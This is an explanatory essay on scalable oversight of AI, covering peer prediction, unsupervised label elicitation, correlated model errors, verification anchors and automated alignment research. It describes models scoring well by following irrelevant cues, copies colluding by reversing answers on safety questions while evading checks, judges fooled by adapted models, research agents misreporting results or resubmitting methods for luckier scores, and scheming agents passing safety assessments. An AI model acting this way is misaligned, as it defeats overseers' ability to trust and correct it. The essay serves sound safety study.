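Suppose two models honestly answer yes-or-no questions, that "yes" is correct for half of them, and that each model is right 80% of the time, with independent errors. Both are right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the questions and both are wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. Two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question always match, so the models agree on 68% of shared questions. Their answers to different questions agree half the time, by chance. Each model's score is the agreement on shared questions minus the agreement on different ones, or 0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18.

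| What the two models do | Agreement on the same question | Agreement on different questions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both answer honestly | 68% | 50% | 0.18 |
| Both always say yes | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| One is honest, the other always says yes | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| One is honest, the other reverses its answers | 32% | 50% | −0.18 |
| Both reverse their answers | 68% | 50% | 0.18 |
| Both follow an irrelevant cue present in half the questions | 100% | 50% | 0.50 |

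The subtraction removes the reward for saying yes to everything. Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that careful, honest answering is an equilibrium and that no other equilibrium gives a higher score. Their proof assumes that participants' reports are linked only through the right answer.

In the last row of the table, that assumption fails. Suppose both models say yes whenever a question is longer than average. They always agree on the same question and agree only by chance on different ones, so they score 0.50 without considering the content of the questions. If one of them went back to answering honestly, it would score 0.

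How reliable does such a cue have to be? If both models detect something with accuracy a, and their errors are independent, their score is

a² + (1 − a)² − ½ = (2a − 1)²/2.

Models that detect the truth with 80% accuracy score 0.18, while models that detect length with 90% accuracy score 0.32. Honest answers score highest only if the models can agree on the truth more reliably than on anything else. This condition is hard to meet on difficult questions, because the models will often get the answer wrong but can still detect superficial features almost perfectly.

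### Cheap cues and a few trusted checks

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, study this problem among students who grade one another's essays. A student can notice cues such as an essay's length, formatting and grammatical mistakes at a glance. Gao and colleagues prove that a reward scheme that uses only the students' reports, without advance knowledge of the statistics of honest grading, can't guarantee that honest grading earns the highest reward. If honest grading takes effort and noticing a cue takes none, there are always cases in which every student would do better by following the cue.

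Experiments with people have had mixed results. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a survey, describes a 2014 study in which online workers played a very simple peer-prediction game and could see what each combination of reports would earn. They soon coordinated on untruthful reports that paid more. People with no incentive to be truthful were more honest, so the survey concludes that the payments made things worse. Gao and colleagues cite other studies in which people did report truthfully. The 2014 game is the closer match for reinforcement learning because its players, like a model in training, had many rounds to learn which reports paid more.

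A few trusted checks may work better. Gao and colleagues consider a teacher who asks students to grade essays and also grades some of them. Students earn points for matching the teacher's grades, and a fixed number of points for every other essay. Suppose careful grading takes effort that a student values at 1 point, and a careful grader earns 10 points more than a hasty one whenever the teacher checks. The teacher then has to check just over 10% of the essays to make careful grading worthwhile.

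Gao and colleagues prove that, for all the general-purpose schemes they examined, adding peer prediction never reduces the number of checks needed and may increase it, even though it supplies an extra incentive on unchecked essays. A peer score rewards each student for doing what the others do, so if the others are hasty, the checks have to outweigh that reward as well as the effort of careful work.

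### Peer prediction with language models

Language models usually write free-form answers, which rarely match word for word. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, therefore use another model, called the expert, to measure how much one answer helps to predict another. If model A and model B answer the same question, A's score is

log P(B's answer, given A's answer) − log P(B's answer),

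where the expert supplies both probabilities. If reading A's answer raises the expert's probability for B's answer from 10% to 40%, A earns ln 4, or about 1.39. If it lowers the probability from 10% to 5%, A loses about 0.69. Every model takes a turn at being scored against the others. The idea is that a well-informed answer helps the expert predict even a worse model's mistakes, in the way that someone who solves a tricky problem can often guess where others will slip.

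To test this in training, Qiu and colleagues first made Llama 3.1 8B less truthful by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then tried to reverse this by training it on 120,000 pairs of answers, one with a high peer-prediction score and one with a low score. The expert was SmolLM, with 135 million parameters, about a sixtieth of Llama's size. Training on these pairs recovered most of the lost accuracy and worked better than training on a judge model's verdicts, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters. The 37,079 questions covered 85 subjects, and the researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

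The conditions were favourable, however. The answers came from four copies of Llama, only one of which was instructed to deceive, so most of the answers already had honesty in common. The researchers also scored a fixed set of answers before training on them, so the model could not adapt to the expert over repeated rounds. The model in Zhou's experiment learned to fool its judge by adapting in this way.

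Qiu and colleagues also tested whether the scores could distinguish honest models from deceptive ones. Judge models did worse than guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction became more reliable as the size gap widened and still worked when the models were over 100 times larger than the expert. The researchers compare the expert to a juror. A weak juror depends more on witnesses than a capable one who can work out most of the case alone, so honest testimony helps the weak juror more and false testimony does more damage.

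In the detailed results, size alone doesn't explain which experts work. When an honest and a deceptive copy of Qwen2.5 7B answered the same questions, an expert with 360 million parameters gave the honest copy the higher score 79% of the time. A 3B expert did so only 44% of the time, while a 1.5B and a 7B expert both did so more than 70% of the time. Qiu and colleagues recommend choosing an expert by testing it on questions with known answers.

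Detecting deception is also different from detecting mistakes. In a comparison using models with 0.5B to 8B parameters, peer-prediction scores had a correlation of 0.19 with correctness when the expert was a 0.5B model. With a 7B expert the correlation was −0.16, so correct answers tended to score slightly lower than incorrect ones. When a 7B judge model graded the answers directly, its grades had a correlation of 0.24 with correctness. Developers who have a judge that good would do better to use it than peer prediction, at least when the models aren't trying to deceive it.

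Results also varied by subject. Across the question categories within each subject, the correlation between average score and average accuracy was 0.80 for mathematics, 0.82 for biology, 0.02 for the humanities and −0.56 for general knowledge. Qiu and colleagues suggest that models' background beliefs differ less in science. If so, peer prediction works best in subjects where developers can often check answers by other means.

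### Training a model on its own consistent labels

A single model can also supply all the reports. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) uses one model's labels for many examples as the reports, and scores each label by how well the others predict it. The method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), is based on the view that a model trained on vast amounts of text already has concepts such as mathematical correctness, so developers only need to bring them out.

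ICM searches for the set of labels with the highest value of

U = α × (mutual predictability) − (number of contradictions).

To measure mutual predictability, a program hides one label, shows the model the other examples with their labels, and records the log probability the model assigns to the hidden label. It does this for every example and sums the results. The weight α sets how much this sum matters relative to contradictions, such as marking two different answers to one problem as correct. Without the penalty for contradictions, the search could label every example "true", making the labels perfectly predictable but useless.

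Wen and colleagues illustrate this with claims about which of two actions is more harmless. One pair of claims compares honesty with lying, and another compares writing correct code with cheating on its tests. The model is logically consistent as long as it doesn't accept both claims in a pair, so it could prefer honesty to lying but cheating to correct code. But those choices don't fit any single idea of harmlessness, so neither helps to predict the other. Preferring honesty and correct code gives a higher score.

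The search begins with a small number of random labels, typically eight. It then repeats these steps:

1. Pick an example and give it the label that the model finds most likely, given the others.
2. Resolve any contradictions this creates, changing earlier labels if necessary.
3. Keep the change if U rises. If U falls, keep it only occasionally, and less often as the search goes on.

Developers then train the model on the finished labels. When Wen and colleagues trained a model this way to judge solutions to school mathematics problems, its accuracy was 77.0%, compared with 78.1% after training on the correct labels. The figures for recognising common misconceptions were 90.9% and 92.0%. ICM reached 68.0% on choosing the more helpful and harmless of two replies, compared with 65.5% for training on labels from individual human annotators.

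The researchers also tested ICM on a task that people do badly. The model read two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and had to say which the man wrote. People were right 60% of the time and ICM about 80%, almost the same as training on the correct labels. Scalable oversight needs results like this, since human labels would have held the model back. The researchers could confirm the result only because the bloggers had stated their gender.

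In the largest test, ICM used the pretrained version of Claude Sonnet 4 to label 5,000 pairs of replies, and the researchers trained a reward model on those labels. An assistant trained with this reward model scored as well on average as one trained with a reward model based on Anthropic's production-quality human labels. It scored better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and coding. The scores came from another reward model, the one Anthropic used for Claude Opus 4, so the test shows that ICM can produce an assistant that an existing referee rates well, without using that referee in training. The test can't show whether ICM would have corrected the referee's mistakes.

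*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theoretical reason why consistency might help. Many sets of labels fit the few facts that developers know, and the paper recommends the set to which a pretrained model assigns the highest probability as a whole. In effect, the model's pretraining text supplies the missing evidence. The paper therefore calls the process semi-supervised, even though the search for coherent labels uses no human labels.

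### When something is more salient than truth

ICM can only find a concept that stands out to the model. Wen and colleagues demonstrated this with pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. They told the model only to choose the better poem. ICM did no better than guessing, because the model did not associate mentioning the sun with being a better poem.

That failure is far less harmful than finding a different concept and treating it as the truth. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested how easily this happens. The researchers, one of whom had also worked on ICM, used a similar method that repeatedly relabels examples but needs less compute, along with several methods that read a model's internal activations. They did not run ICM itself.

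One experiment used mathematics problems, each with one correct and one incorrect solution, and added an irrelevant feature to one of the two at random. When the feature was a statement that a character agreed with the solution, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. Features that probably stood out more to the model lowered accuracy more.

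When the methods labeled a collection of political statements as true or false, nearly all of them produced labels that matched the speaker's political leaning better than the facts. Political leaning is an example of the irrelevant cue from the table above. Developers would find it hard to remove, because a political claim keeps its leaning even when rewording changes its length.

Another problem is that dangerous behaviour is usually rare. When at least 99% of the training examples were safe computer commands, no fully unsupervised method ranked a safe sequence above a malicious one in more than 75% of comparisons (guessing would give 50%). A method trained on labelled examples of which of two numbers is larger reached 87% with a 70B model, but only 67% with an 8B model. So even a little ground truth from an unrelated task could help, but not reliably.

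The methods were also about as confident about political value judgments as about mathematics, so a developer couldn't use their confidence to filter out questions without a factual answer. Combining several methods helped only partly. Canavan and colleagues worry most that such failures would go unnoticed. For instance, a developer who wanted to detect AI systems breaking the law in ways people would miss would have no correct labels to check the method against, and so couldn't tell if it had learned something else.

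### How often models make the same mistakes

Models may agree on wrong answers even without an irrelevant cue, because they have learned the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured this agreement on two public leaderboards. On one, 71 models answered about 14,000 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. On the other leaderboard, with 349 models and up to ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

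Some of this overlap is unsurprising, since one wrong option is often more plausible than the others. This kind of agreement is still a problem for a method that treats agreement as evidence of truth. Some of the overlap could also come from mistakes in the answer key, which would mark models wrong when they agreed on the right answer, and that would not count against the method. In the most extreme case, models from Google and the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on more than 99.8% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

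Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after the researchers controlled for company and architecture. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) also found, in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, that models' mistakes become more similar as their capabilities increase. If this trend continues, agreement between models will become weaker evidence that they are right, just as developers come to rely on it more.

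Shared errors can reverse a ranking based on peer prediction. Return to the yes-no questions, with a partner model that is right 80% of the time:

| Model being scored | Its accuracy | Share of its errors in common with the partner | Agreement | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors independent | 80% | 20% | 68% | 0.18 |
| Errors independent | 90% | 20% | 74% | 0.24 |
| Errors shared | 80% | 60% | 84% | 0.34 |

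The model with shared errors gets the highest score, although it is no more accurate than the model in the top row and less accurate than the 90% model. It outscores the 90% model whenever it shares more than 35% of its errors with the partner.

Goel and colleagues' measure of similarity would detect the problem. In its simplest form, it compares how often two models agree with how often they would agree if their errors were independent. Two models with 80% accuracy would then agree 68% of the time, so an agreement of 84% gives a similarity of (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.5, where 0 means independent errors and 1 means identical answers. But calculating the 68% requires knowing how accurate the models are, and peer prediction is supposed to work without that knowledge.

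Judge models have the same weakness. Kim and colleagues found that judges overestimate the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, because they mark a wrong answer as correct when they would have made the same mistake. They underestimate stronger models because they mark a correct answer as wrong when they would have got the question wrong themselves. In Goel and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5 72B judged that the small Qwen2.5 7B was right 71% of the time and the larger Llama 3.1 70B 67% of the time. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, their real accuracy was 41% and 51%. Across 39 models, the nine judges gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. A judge can therefore be biased even when it isn't one of the models being compared.

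### Keeping errors independent

Kim and colleagues' results suggest that choosing models from different companies with different designs reduces their agreement on errors only modestly. On the larger leaderboard, sharing a company was associated with about 7 percentage points more agreement on errors, and sharing an architecture with about 8. Average agreement was almost 30 points above chance.

Adding more models doesn't solve the problem either. Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty remains close to an equilibrium when models have different background beliefs, as long as there are enough participants and experts drawn from a varied population. This protects against lies aimed at particular experts, but not against an error that the whole population shares.

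Shi and colleagues' comparison of human committees with AI models suggested that people are a more promising source of independent errors. A peer-prediction scheme could use human reports on a sample of questions without assuming they are correct.

Developers could also give the models different evidence. To check a program for a back door, they might have one model read the code and another only observe what the program does when it runs. If both report a back door, they are less likely to be responding to the same misleading comment in the code. This is closer to the original theory, which assumes that each participant has private information about the same fact. It works only for questions that have several separate sources of evidence.

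Differences between models can also help in training. In Goel and colleagues' experiments, a stronger model trained on a weaker model's labels improved more when the two were less alike.

### Collusion

Models could also deliberately agree on wrong answers without communicating during the test. Gao and colleagues point out that participants can create a shared cue from any description by hashing it, or running the text through a formula that turns it into an apparently random number. Two models that say yes whenever the number is even would always agree and score 0.50. They would be right only half the time on questions with known answers, so developers would soon notice.

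Reversing answers is harder to detect. Suppose two models are honest except on questions about their own safety, where both say the opposite of what they believe. As the table of strategies shows, two models that reverse their answers score 0.18, the same as two honest ones. The formula doesn't reward reversal, but models with some other motive to mislead could do it without lowering their scores.

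Dasgupta and Ghosh rule out collusion by assuming that participants don't know who their partners are. This is reasonable for strangers on a crowdsourcing site, but copies of one model can collude without knowing their partners, because each can expect the others to follow the same rule. Training them together might produce such a rule without any intention to collude. An equilibrium protects honesty because nobody gains by being the only one to change. That protection doesn't cover an update to shared weights, which changes every copy at once.

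Qiu and colleagues' theorems cover only a model that deceives alone, but they also ran a small test with more deceivers. Four copies of Llama 3.1 8B answered questions, with Mistral 7B as the expert. A single deceptive copy scored lower than the honest ones, but when there were two or three deceptive copies, they scored higher. With a much smaller expert, the honest copies still scored higher when two of the four were deceptive, and the results were mixed when three were. The deceptive copies were told to mislead but had no common plan, so a coordinated group might have done better.

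Checking answers against known ones makes collusion riskier, but peer scores can still reward it. Suppose developers check some answers to the yes-no questions and score them by the same formula, with the correct answer in place of the partner's. An honest model then averages 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 on a checked question, and a model that reverses its answers averages −0.3. If its partner is also reversing, a model gains by returning to honesty only when developers check more than 37.5% of the questions. Below that, it loses more from disagreeing with its partner than it gains from the checks. If unchecked questions earned a fixed score instead, any rate of checking would favour honesty, as long as honest answers took no extra effort. Neither arrangement works on a topic where nobody knows any of the answers, and colluding models could limit their reversals to such topics.

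## What people must still decide

A developer who wants to catch colluding models needs some questions whose answers people have already established. People must also judge the last claim in dispute in a debate, confirm the formal statement given to a proof checker, and choose the criterion for training by prediction. Each method may well move the human referee to a different step rather than remove the need for one.

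### A reference from outside the record

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) turn this suspicion into a general argument in *The Ineliminable Anchor*. Checking a system means comparing what it did with something trusted, such as a reliable label or an authorised specification. They call any point where such a reference enters the system an anchor, and argue that the system's own records cannot always supply one.

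A bibliography entry with authors, title, journal and year looks the same whether or not the cited paper exists. A checker who reads only the citing paper must therefore give the same verdict in both cases, and will be wrong in one of them. Adding more checkers who read the same page does not help, so someone has to search the literature.

An AI agent's logs can have the same gap. Suppose a coding agent must update a service it can reach only through an alias, and the alias secretly points to a different service. The agent's instructions, code and log would be identical to those of a correct run, so no monitor, however capable, could use the log to tell the two runs apart.

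Outside information can make a large difference in practice. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites a test in which auditors looked for hidden faults in the methods of AI-produced research. They were right 53.7% of the time with only the finished paper, which is barely better than guessing, and 81.5% of the time with records of how the work was done.

So far, this is an argument for using more information, not for involving people. A program can search a literature database, and those auditors improved because they saw more of the record. Li and colleagues accept that developers can automate such checks after validating them. Their proof also applies only to a monitor that must never be wrong, and someone has to show that two indistinguishable runs could occur in each deployment.

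Li and colleagues consider only AI systems that serve human purposes, and for these a responsible person or institution has the authority to set the standard of success. They cite a 2024 case in which Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that a discount could be claimed after the trip. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, but the tribunal disagreed. An AI system can draft, interpret and apply a policy, but the airline is still responsible for it.

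This conclusion follows largely from the definition, since a system can't serve human purposes unless people have some. It also doesn't settle how often people need to be asked, since one authorisation might cover a million checks.

### People as the source of human values

Bridgers, Jain and colleagues, then at Google DeepMind, made a related claim that people are "definitionally" accurate about human values, while arguing that people and AI should share the work of oversight. A commenter objected that people answer the same question differently in different contexts, sometimes disagree with their own answers on reflection, and might even prefer an AI's answer.

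The group replied that it had meant only that people are "definitionally the source of information about human values", even if that information is hard to get. Snap judgments may be a poor way to get it. To write a constitution for an AI system, for example, trained participants could instead discuss a series of questions. An AI could turn their answers into draft principles and show what these would mean in particular situations. The participants would then criticise the draft, and the AI would point out where their criticisms contradicted what they had said before.

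The commenter was not persuaded, and replied that people's conclusions depend on what they happen to have read and how someone frames the arguments, so it is unclear what a more accurate answer would be. Snap judgments may also be part of what people value about being human. The commenter added that a committee is a physical system, so a sufficiently good AI could predict its decision. The committee would then not need to meet, and nobody could manipulate its members. Bridgers and colleagues asked how anyone would know the predictions were accurate, and pointed out that values change over time.

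Developers could settle part of this by holding real meetings. They might convene the committee on 50 questions a year, compare its decisions with the AI's predictions, and rely on the predictions for other questions as long as the two matched.

Predicting the committee's decisions does not protect against manipulation, however. If a misleading proposal would persuade the real members, an accurate prediction would be that they approve it. An AI that searches thousands of proposals for one the committee is predicted to approve could therefore find the misleading ones without any contact with the committee.

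### Does this model flatter its users?

How much people can hand over to AI depends on the decision. Someone has to choose a question, such as whether a model flatters its users, then set a standard for a good answer and check whether a particular answer meets it.

Choosing this question means spending less time on others, such as whether the model gives dangerous advice. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton tested whether AI models can make such choices. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals for AI safety research and asked ten researchers to score them. They then gave AI models 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher had strongly preferred one over the other. The best model, Claude Fable 5, picked the preferred proposal 60% of the time, and no other model clearly beat guessing. Other researchers' scores matched the preference 77% of the time.

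The experts' figure is high partly because the benchmark left out the difficult pairs. When researchers compared proposals written for the same prompt, they initially agreed only 53% of the time. Agreement reached 68% only for preferences that a researcher still held with strong confidence after discussing them with a colleague. The benchmark also measures which projects researchers like, not which turn out to be useful. AI models can already suggest many questions, but neither the models nor individual experts can reliably choose between them.

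The developer next has to decide what counts as flattery. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) defines it as giving in to a user's stated belief instead of holding to the truth. That definition is easy to test, but it doesn't cover a model that praises a bad poem.

Whether a model passes a test for flattery can depend on how the developer defines flattery. Suppose a test has 1,000 conversations. In 200 of them the user states a false belief, and the model gives in 10 times. In the other 800 the user shares weak writing, and the model overpraises it 240 times. If the developer allows flattery in at most 10% of conversations, the model passes when only giving in to false beliefs counts (10 of 200, or 5%) and fails when overpraise counts too (250 of 1,000, or 25%). Even if every reply were judged correctly, the developer would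 still have to choose between these definitions. An AI could draft both and find cases where they differ, but someone has to decide whether overpraising weak writing matters.

Checking replies against the chosen standard is the easiest part to automate. Chen and colleagues went further and had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to fix ten kinds of bad behaviour, including flattery. The agents proposed training methods, and a separate program scored the resulting models on three to five benchmarks for each behaviour. For all ten, the model trained with the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. When the agents optimised against a single benchmark, the improvement did not carry over. The researchers also found and excluded cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs. Some agents had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a luckier score.

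Chen and colleagues suggest that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents find promising methods, and people then refine those methods. Most routine checks could arguably be left to AI too. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of items, and combining their verdicts raised accuracy by 0.4 percentage points over the AI alone.

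### A convincing but wrong safety assessment

Other standards are much harder to write down. Leike distinguishes crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, from fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria for success. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge. Almost anyone can tell whether a photograph shows a bus, even if they can't say exactly how. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, by Aleksandr Bowkis, Irving and two others at the UK AI Security Institute, is about fuzzy tasks on which human judgment is systematically flawed.

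Bowkis and colleagues consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps study the next. People and agents combine the research into an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the new generation is scheming, meaning that it is pursuing a hidden goal. If the risk looks low enough, developers deploy the new agents, which then help assess their successors. The assessment could be badly wrong even if no agent sabotages anything.

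One danger is that individual findings are wrong. Nobody can safely give a powerful system the chance to cause a disaster and see what it does, so researchers rely on substitutes such as honesty tests. They must then judge how much a good score on such a test reveals about behaviour in more dangerous situations. If reviewers tend to overrate this evidence, agents trained on their approval will overrate it too. Agents may also make mistakes that a human researcher wouldn't, such as saving a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model that it was being tested.

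Research agents already misreport their work. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) distinguishes numbers that agents invent from real numbers that they attach to the wrong experiment. But in the two case studies in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), the agents dropped their more marketable claims in favour of negative results. The researchers also found five cases in which helper agents misrepresented results, and the lead agent caught all five.

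Errors of interpretation are harder to catch than a misplaced number, which a careful reader can find by comparing the report with the log. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes agents that reviewed 72 student projects and reliably found technical, code and data problems but missed problems of interpretation and context. People struggle with these too. In a trial the survey cites, 68% of 203 human reviewers did not notice that a paper's results failed to support its conclusions.

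The other danger is that people combine correct findings badly. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give some evidence that the new agent is not scheming. To put numbers on this, suppose people start at even odds that the agent is safe rather than scheming, and each paper's result is twice as likely from a safe agent as from a scheming one. If the papers are independent, the odds that it is safe rise to 2¹⁰, or 1,024, to 1, and the chance of scheming falls to about 0.1%.

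Now suppose all ten papers rely on the same assumption about how AI models behave. The assumption has a 10% chance of being false, and if it is false, a scheming agent would produce the same results as a safe one. The chance of scheming is then about 9%, and a hundred more papers based on the same assumption would hardly lower that chance. The assessment can be overconfident even if no single paper contains a mistake.

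A commenter on *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* thought this danger was overstated, because people will know that AI-generated research is unreliable and give it less weight. The commenter saw the main harm as wasted effort, since millions of papers might count for no more than thousands. But giving each paper less weight is not enough if the papers share an assumption. Suppose readers treat each result as only 1.2 times as likely to come from a safe agent as from a scheming one. Ten papers would leave a cautious 14% chance of scheming, but a hundred would reduce it to about one in 80 million, while the true figure stayed near 9%. Readers would need to discount the collection as a whole, which requires them to suspect the shared assumption.

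In most fields, later experiments eventually expose such mistakes. Physicists gave up the ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light waves, after experiments and a better theory counted against it. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* explains that alignment researchers may not be able to correct their mistakes this way, because they can learn from trial and error only when the outcomes are safe to observe. An overconfident assessment could lead developers to deploy a dangerous system before anyone found the error.

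### Breaking a fuzzy question into parts

Bowkis and colleagues discuss two ways to train agents for this work. The first is that developers could train them on related tasks that are easier to judge, such as predicting the results of existing honesty tests, and hope that the agents also become good at designing new tests. But to confirm this, somebody would have to judge the new tests, which is the task people found difficult to begin with.

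The alternative is scalable oversight, which often means breaking a fuzzy question into smaller ones. "Is this model too flattering to release?" might become four questions:

- How often does the model give in to false beliefs?
- How often does it overpraise weak work?
- Do the test conversations resemble real ones?
- Do the answers, taken together, justify releasing it?

Once people have set the standard, a judge model can count the cases for the first two. Deciding whether the tests resemble real use takes some knowledge of the users, and the decision to release is still fuzzy. Bowkis and colleagues think splitting up the judgment is worthwhile if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but they don't know how often this is true of alignment research.

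Recombining the parts is a separate problem. In the original form of debate, a claim breaks down into steps that combine by logic, as the invoice subtotals did by addition, but a safety assessment combines probabilities that may depend on one another in unknown ways. Irving, who helped invent debate, and his co-authors say existing methods do not handle this well. Steinhardt's hope of reducing complex properties to simpler ones faces the same difficulty.

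Bowkis and colleagues suggest having agents condense a large body of research into a few new studies. A separate agent would read only these studies and try to predict the conclusions of the original research. The more accurate its predictions, the higher the studies would score. People would have far less to read and a better chance of spotting a shared assumption. The score would not help them spot it, because studies that reproduced a shared mistake would still predict the original conclusions well.

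A commenter who tests physical AI systems argued that the fuzzy part is smaller than the paper suggests. Engineers can measure which relevant situations their tests cover and look systematically for ones they missed. This would help with the question about realistic conversations. The commenter conceded that it would not show whether a test is relevant to alignment at all, or how to combine correlated evidence.

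Another commenter worried about asking the wrong question from the start. Before the 2008 financial crisis, analysts priced complex loans using data from years when house prices had only risen. Each model worked within that assumption, but the overall position was disastrous. Some aircraft flew into the ground while the autopilot did exactly what its specification required. More checks against the specification would not have prevented those crashes, because it left out how pilots might misunderstand the autopilot.

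Breaking a question into parts can catch many errors in individual findings, but it is much less useful for catching errors in shared assumptions. It can reveal that people chose the wrong question only if someone is free to challenge that choice.

### Setting a standard once

People may still have far less to do than these problems suggest. The training run described at the beginning needed 936,000 verdicts, which would take one person 15,600 hours, or almost eight working years, at one minute each. Suppose five experts each spend 40 hours agreeing on a standard for flattery, then ten minutes is spent on each of 500 sample verdicts to check whether a judge model applies it properly. That takes 283 hours in total, and the experts can look up facts, argue with one another and use AI to find awkward cases.

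This fits the argument in *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* that human time is often the real constraint. The drawback is that a mistake in the standard affects all 936,000 verdicts, while a tired annotator's mistake affects only one. People would need to revisit the standard when new cases expose its flaws or when their values change.

Li and colleagues offer a way to work out how often people should check an agent's progress. If each step is correct with probability at least p, provided that all earlier steps were correct, then L steps in a row are all correct with probability at least p^L. To keep this above a target τ, checks can be at most

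L = ln τ / ln p

steps apart, rounded down. With p = 95% and a target of 50%, that is 13 steps. With p = 99%, it is 68, so people can check less often as agents become more reliable.

The quality of the checks matters a great deal. In their example of a 100-step task with a check every 13 steps, if each check corrects 99% of errors, the probability that any check leaves an error in place is at most 3.8%. If each check corrected only 60%, close to how often participants in the heart-sound trial resisted an AI that was always wrong, that upper limit would be 82%. People may therefore use their time better by doing a few careful checks than many hurried ones.

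Leike is optimistic that this lighter role will be enough for much of alignment research. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Leike concedes that Anthropic made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks in 2025, despite working on them for much of the year. But researchers could write a careful rubric, let agents optimise against it, and refine it until it was hard to exploit. Agents could also try many ideas and repeat the most interesting experiments, which would partly make up for poor taste in choosing them. Decisions that depend on taste currently take up only a small fraction of research time, so people could keep making them.

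A reply to Leike's post argues that fuzzy decisions are too widespread for this. An agent that writes code for an experiment also decides what to plot, which patterns matter and how to explain them. A person can't review these decisions separately because they occur throughout the project, and related models may make the same mistakes in them.

This objection is more serious for some tasks than for others. A rubric for flattery can cover most of what a developer cares about, and people can add to it when users complain about something it missed. A rubric for an overall safety assessment would have to specify how much each kind of evidence counts and how the pieces depend on one another. Writing such a rubric requires turning a vague concern into a precise question and judging whether the question captures the concern. Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*,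 considers this kind of work the main bottleneck in alignment research. In March 2026, Africa expected AI to help with ideas but not to replace human judgment on this within 18 months.
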